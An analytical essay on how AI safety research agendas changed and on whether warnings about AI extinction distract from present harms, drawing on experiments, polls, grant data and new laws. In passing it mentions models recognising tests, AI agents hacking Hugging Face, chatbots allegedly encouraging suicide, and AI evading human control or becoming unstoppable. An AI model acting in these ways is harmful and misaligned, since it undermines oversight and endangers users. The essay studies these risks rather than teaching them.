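| Main areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Most capable systems | "AGI and ASI control problem" | "Controlling and evaluating highly capable AI systems" |
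| Corrigibility | An entry of its own | No such entry; a companion report covers interrupting agents |
| Mental health | One possible subject for field tests | A separate policy area with its own priorities |
| Sexual deepfakes | Deepfakes in general, as a subject for field tests and detection | A separate policy area, including child safety |

Both versions use "general-purpose AI", so the term can't be why the priorities changed between them. The contributors instead cite more cyberattacks using AI, far more sexual images made with AI without consent, suicides in which chatbots played a part, and models anyone can download that had come within 3 to 12 months of the leading ones. Prevention had clearly not been enough, so resilience became an area of its own.

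The revised agenda gives more attention to both present harms and loss of control, while AGI is less prominent in its headings. It treats models that recognise tests as a practical obstacle to safety testing. It also includes questions about how far companies have automated their own research and whether people can trust one AI system to supervise another.

Two documents are limited evidence, though. Attendance differed between the meetings, and contributors to the revision disagreed about how to rank its priorities. An agenda also doesn't record how researchers spend their time. A better test would compare grants and papers before and after each meeting, and check whether work on corrigibility declined once it lost its entry in the agenda.

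### Existential risk without AGI or agents

Critch and Krueger (2020) had already tried a more thorough change of vocabulary in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They wanted to study how AI could cause human extinction without assuming AGI, superintelligence or even a system with goals of its own. At the time, they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length.

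In place of AGI, Critch and Krueger introduced "prepotent AI", a kind of transformative AI whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of people could stop or reverse. They give three abilities that might make a system prepotent: doing science and engineering better than all human experts together, copying itself faster than people can respond, and manipulating whole nations. They argue that AI might not need general intelligence to be dangerous, just as a virus can kill an animal by multiplying, without being more intelligent than the animal.

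The argument for extinction also doesn't depend on the system having a hostile goal. People need oxygen, liquid water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore kill people, so a system that made such changes and couldn't be stopped would probably kill everyone unless its makers had taken great care to prevent that. The conclusion depends heavily on the system being unstoppable, and it is hard to see how testers could establish before release that a system was prepotent.

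Critch and Krueger describe people as delegating tasks to AI and ask whether people can understand a system, instruct it and regain control when something goes wrong. Shalizi doubts that language models are really agents, but researchers can study all three questions without settling that.

This vocabulary led Andrew Critch and David Krueger to different priorities in "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020). They thought that safety research had concentrated on one person delegating to one system, although a successful system would soon have many copies and rivals, and many people would want a say in how it behaves. They point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs belonging to competing firms contributed to a sudden fall in share prices, even though each program could have been doing what its owner wanted. Several of their 29 research directions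 therefore concern many people, many systems or both, and they discuss the possible harmful side effects of each direction. They also say that problems of fairness and accountability could eventually become matters of survival if AI comes to affect the world much more.

Critch and Krueger still chose extinction as the outcome to prevent, and deliberately left out most other harms. Giving up the concept of AGI led them to consider more ways disaster could happen, but it didn't make present harms a higher priority. Some of the problems they identified have since become practical. The 2026 Singapore agenda has a section on making agents trustworthy when they deal with each other, because companies already use agents that act for people with competing interests.

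## Does attention to catastrophic risk crowd out present harms?

Critch and Krueger left most harms other than extinction out of their research agenda, but other researchers could still study those harms. Critics of AI safety have a broader worry, that warnings of catastrophe lead the public, funders and legislators to neglect the people AI already hurts. This distraction argument has little support from the evidence on public opinion, and its claim about funding is largely untested. The evidence on law is mixed but mostly against the argument, and the critics' best example is a decision by the British government.

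### Concern, money and law

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs, from newspapers and blogs, the argument that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms. According to this argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. These effects then keep people from dealing with misinformation, loss of privacy and biased decisions.

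Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, so some sympathy with the people being criticised is likely. But Swoboda and colleagues are right that critics need to show cause and effect. ChatGPT's success, for example, could explain both the investment in AI and the alarm about it.

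The four effects also need different kinds of evidence, so it helps to sort the argument by what might run short.

| Claim | What happens if it is true | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms | Concern about present harms falls after warnings |
| Money | Funders move money and staff from present harms to catastrophic risk | The same funders cut one as they increase the other |
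| Law | Officials make rules about catastrophe instead of present harms | Bills on present harms stall, or agencies drop the subject, because of catastrophic risk |

Evidence for one claim doesn't settle the others. Voters could worry equally about both dangers while their legislature found time for only one bill.

All three claims depend on what would otherwise have happened. If a foundation's grants for work on discrimination rose from $10 million to $15 million but would have reached $20 million without the warnings, the warnings cost that work $5 million. Diverting attention from present harms is harmful only if they deserved it more, which depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is.

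### The warnings of autumn 2026

The argument became prominent again after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in early September, OpenAI's leaders said AI was entering a frightening phase that people might not be able to control. Days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of extinction. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. In the post, which Marcus reproduces, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%.

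The warnings reached a large audience. In a poll completed on 20 September, 69% of respondents said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that month, as they have about once a year since 2023. Sinha blames the language people use about AI, arguing that it misdirects public concern and derails law. One example is the word "hallucination", which suggests that a model normally perceives the truth and sometimes lapses, although the model produces true and false statements by the same process. A regulator misled by the word might treat false statements as rare faults. This worry about one word is reasonable, but Sinha doesn't measure whether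 talk of superintelligence has changed what people worry about.

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* that the neglected danger is global warming. They expect AI to account for 3% of the world's energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the extra demand. They also call the expectation of imminent AGI baseless, since nobody can say how to build it, and conclude that any rational estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse is minuscule. That conclusion doesn't follow, because not knowing how something might happen is a reason to be uncertain, and someone who is very uncertain shouldn't put the probability near zero. The climate argument doesn't depend on this conclusion, because data centres use energy whether or not AGI arrives. The climate argument also gives the two sides something in common, since the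 slower development that Amodei asks for would probably slow the growth in energy use too.

The distraction argument doesn't require scepticism about AGI. Ethan Mollick thinks current models are close to AGI. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), he says people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but he fears that nobody will be able to talk about anything else, including policies that encourage employers to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

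The attack on Hugging Face, the incident behind the warnings, was a present harm as well as possible evidence of a future one. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts thought such incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic. Tighter oversight of AI agents would be useful to people concerned about either present harms or catastrophic risks.

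### Five headlines about extinction

The best test of the claim about public concern is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

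One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read different content in the same tone.

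Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in May they asked separately about impact and about likelihood over the next ten years. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how reading about extinction changed the ratings.

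| What people rated | Scale | First experiment to ask | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Testing many outcomes will turn up some apparent effects by chance. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, only three of these changes were statistically significant: both increases in AI's perceived capability to cause existential risks, and the February increase in its perceived capability to cause immediate harms. Reading about extinction therefore made people somewhat more worried about it. If it had any reliable effect on their view of present harms, it made AI seem more capable of causing them.

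The one sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less if they happened. That fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it disappeared in June with a larger sample. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

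People in the June experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The article's title includes the unqualified claim that existential risk narratives "do not distract". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

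### Why years of coverage might work differently

Hoes and Gilardi gave participants extra news about extinction without taking away any news about present harms, so their experiments couldn't detect the effect of one story replacing another. If a newspaper has room for one front-page story about AI each week and chooses extinction in forty weeks of the year, for example, its readers will see fewer stories about faulty software that cuts off disabled people's benefits.

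By 2024, even the control group had lived through a year of open letters and headlines about extinction. The experiments therefore measure the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably already seen many, and participants answered straight after reading. Years of repetition could have a larger effect, or people could stop noticing the warnings.

Ratings don't force people to choose, either. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but an editor has to pick a story and a minister has to decide which bill to introduce. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but says they don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue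 that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

### Did worry about everyday harms fall?

Opinion polls cover longer periods and include people who saw the autumn warnings in daily life. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When they had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. The choice doesn't neatly separate present harms from catastrophes, because someone worried about human misuse may be thinking of an engineered disease.

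Another question in the same poll is a better test. It asked about people's daily lives, and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good there. The pollsters found little change since March, but that figure should have fallen if the September warnings had made people less concerned about everyday harms.

Worry about jobs was already growing before the warnings. Gallup found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, and the Quinnipiac University Poll found a rise from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026. TechSpot reports that the share rose from 64% to 71% over two years in Pew Research Center surveys. YouGov found that concern about human extinction had increased since March 2025, and that the shares of people very concerned about particular effects of AI had also risen slightly. During the warnings, CBS News' *Will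 AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, and were still concerned about jobs.

None of these polls shows how much people would have worried about jobs if nobody had warned of extinction. Better AI products could have increased both worries. Still, if fear of extinction distracted people from present harms, public opinion should show some sign of it, and in these surveys the two kinds of concern mostly rose together or held steady. Together with the experiments, the surveys make it unlikely that fear of extinction has greatly reduced the public's concern about present harms.

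### Which warnings make people act?

People can worry about a danger without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers are also campaigners who fear a catastrophe and want the public to demand rules that would reduce the risk.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 people. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This method prevents people from rating every message highly.

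Messages about jobs scored best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked highest among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth of six. One unpopular message pulled down the average for mental health, so that theme might do better with different wording.

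These scores show only how the messages compared with each other, so a person could find all 18 compelling and still put extinction last. The test also didn't measure whether hearing about extinction made anyone care less about jobs. But it suggests that campaigners who talk about extinction struggle to compete with everyday concerns, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction easily displaces those concerns.

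Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in internet searches. Few people searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides involving chatbots. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the well-known open letters. But warnings of extinction can attract a mass audience, at least when they follow a serious incident and come from people inside the companies, as happened in the autumn of 2026.

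They advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children to build support for rules on AI, including rules that reduce the risk of catastrophe. This reverses the distraction argument, because concern about present harms would help people whose main fear is extinction. Whether it also helped workers and children would depend on what the rules required. For example, a law requiring companies to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons would not help a translator who had lost work.

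### Grants and staff

It is plausible that work on catastrophic risk takes resources from work on present harms, because researchers' time and foundations' budgets are limited. This is less plausible when the money comes from donors who would never have funded work on present harms. Someone who gives to AI safety out of concern for people in the distant future might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention rather than research on biased hiring.

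Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who looked for signs that funders had abandoned organisations working on present harms. Grunewald worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about existential risk, so Grunewald's choice of evidence deserves checking. The analysis included grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three organisations: the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI; Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR; and AI for the People. Dividing each grant by its duration gives a rough yearly amount.

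| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years | From $114,000 to $443,000 |
| Ford to DAIR | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years | From $333,000 to $550,000 |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years | From $100,000 to $175,000 |

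In November 2023 ten American philanthropies also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but didn't say when they would spend it. These figures rule out an immediate collapse in funding but not a slower decline, because Ford made its 2023 grants in August, only about three months after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Foundations often take longer than that to change their plans. The list also shows a $1 million MacArthur grant to DAIR in 2021 and no follow-up grant by late 2023, though one missing grant is weak evidence about a funder's priorities.

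The figures for safety are weaker still. Marcus writes that people focused on doom have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars, or more, but gives no source. Even if that is right, a total doesn't show when the money arrived, what it paid for, or whether any of it would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. Marcus also argues that doom talk has worked as marketing, bringing billions of dollars to the AI companies, but money from venture capitalists is unlikely to have come out of the budgets of civil rights groups.

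Paper counts give a rough idea of where researchers spend their time. Roytburg and Miller found nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers at the conferences they studied. But these totals don't show whether one subject was growing at the other's expense, and they leave out most of the work inside companies.

A proper test of crowding out would track the same foundations, government agencies and companies from about 2020 to the present, counting grants and full-time staff for work on catastrophic risk and on present harms. It would also need the applications that funders rejected. If an agency rejected more projects on discrimination after opening a programme on catastrophic risk, while the quality of applications stayed the same, that would be good evidence for the critics' claim. Without such data, the claim that work on catastrophic risk takes money from work on present harms is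 neither confirmed nor refuted.

### What the new laws cover

Recent American laws on the most capable models treat catastrophe as the main danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A program that unfairly refused loans to a million people would not meet this definition.

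| Measure | What triggers it | What it requires or seeks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developing frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
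| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Being a large frontier developer | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed | Superintelligence, or listed "precursor" traits | A ban, a pause in advanced development and a new federal department |
| State attorneys general's lawsuits | Alleged harm to ChatGPT's users and misleading claims of safety | Court action against OpenAI |

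The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York law, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains the audits. None of the three state laws depends on whether a model is AGI. Officials can check a company's revenue, and computing power is at least measurable. Only the proposed ban, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses a threshold close to the AGI frame. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects that the ban's list of precursor traits would cover existing systems, which shows how hard it is to turn superintelligence into a legal test.

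A law about catastrophic risk is evidence of distraction only if it replaced a law about something else, and California's record suggests that it didn't. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from large models, partly because it did not cover smaller, specialised models. In the autumn of 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, and two weeks later he signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express thoughts of suicide.

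Another of their examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as risks from the most powerful models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The revocation removed both kinds of protection, so it doesn't show that one had crowded out the other.

Efforts to address catastrophic risk and present harms have sometimes helped each other. Advocates for children and people worried about catastrophe both opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Arvind Narayanan had once argued that attention to catastrophic risk distracts from present harms, but after Hoes and Gilardi's study appeared, he said he had been wrong. He thought events had not borne out the concern, either for individuals or for the groups that influence policy. In his view, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited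 from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate.

Officials also continued to act on present harms during the autumn warnings. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also say that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The states had probably begun preparing these cases before September, so the warnings may still have discouraged new cases even though they didn't stop these.

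Critics have reason to be concerned that the frontier laws require companies to look for catastrophic dangers before anyone gets hurt, whereas the lawsuits ask courts to respond to injuries that have already happened. A rule that prevented a suicide would have helped the family more than damages won afterward. But California's chatbot law shows that legislators can write preventive rules for present harms too, so concern about catastrophe does not make this difference unavoidable.

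### From AI safety to AI security

Britain's AI Safety Institute is the clearest case of an official body giving up work on a present harm. When the government founded the institute in November 2023, it said the institute would study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

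This supports part of the claim about law and policy, since a public body explicitly narrowed its work and excluded discrimination. But the new remit gave prominence to fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms. Politics could also explain the change. The Trump administration had just taken office and was hostile to work on bias, so a British government that wanted good relations with Washington had a reason to drop the subject.

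The order of events is also evidence against blaming fear of extinction for the institute's shift away from bias. The institute's work included bias in 2023, when the British government hosted an international summit that emphasised existential risk, and stopped including it when ministers turned to national security.
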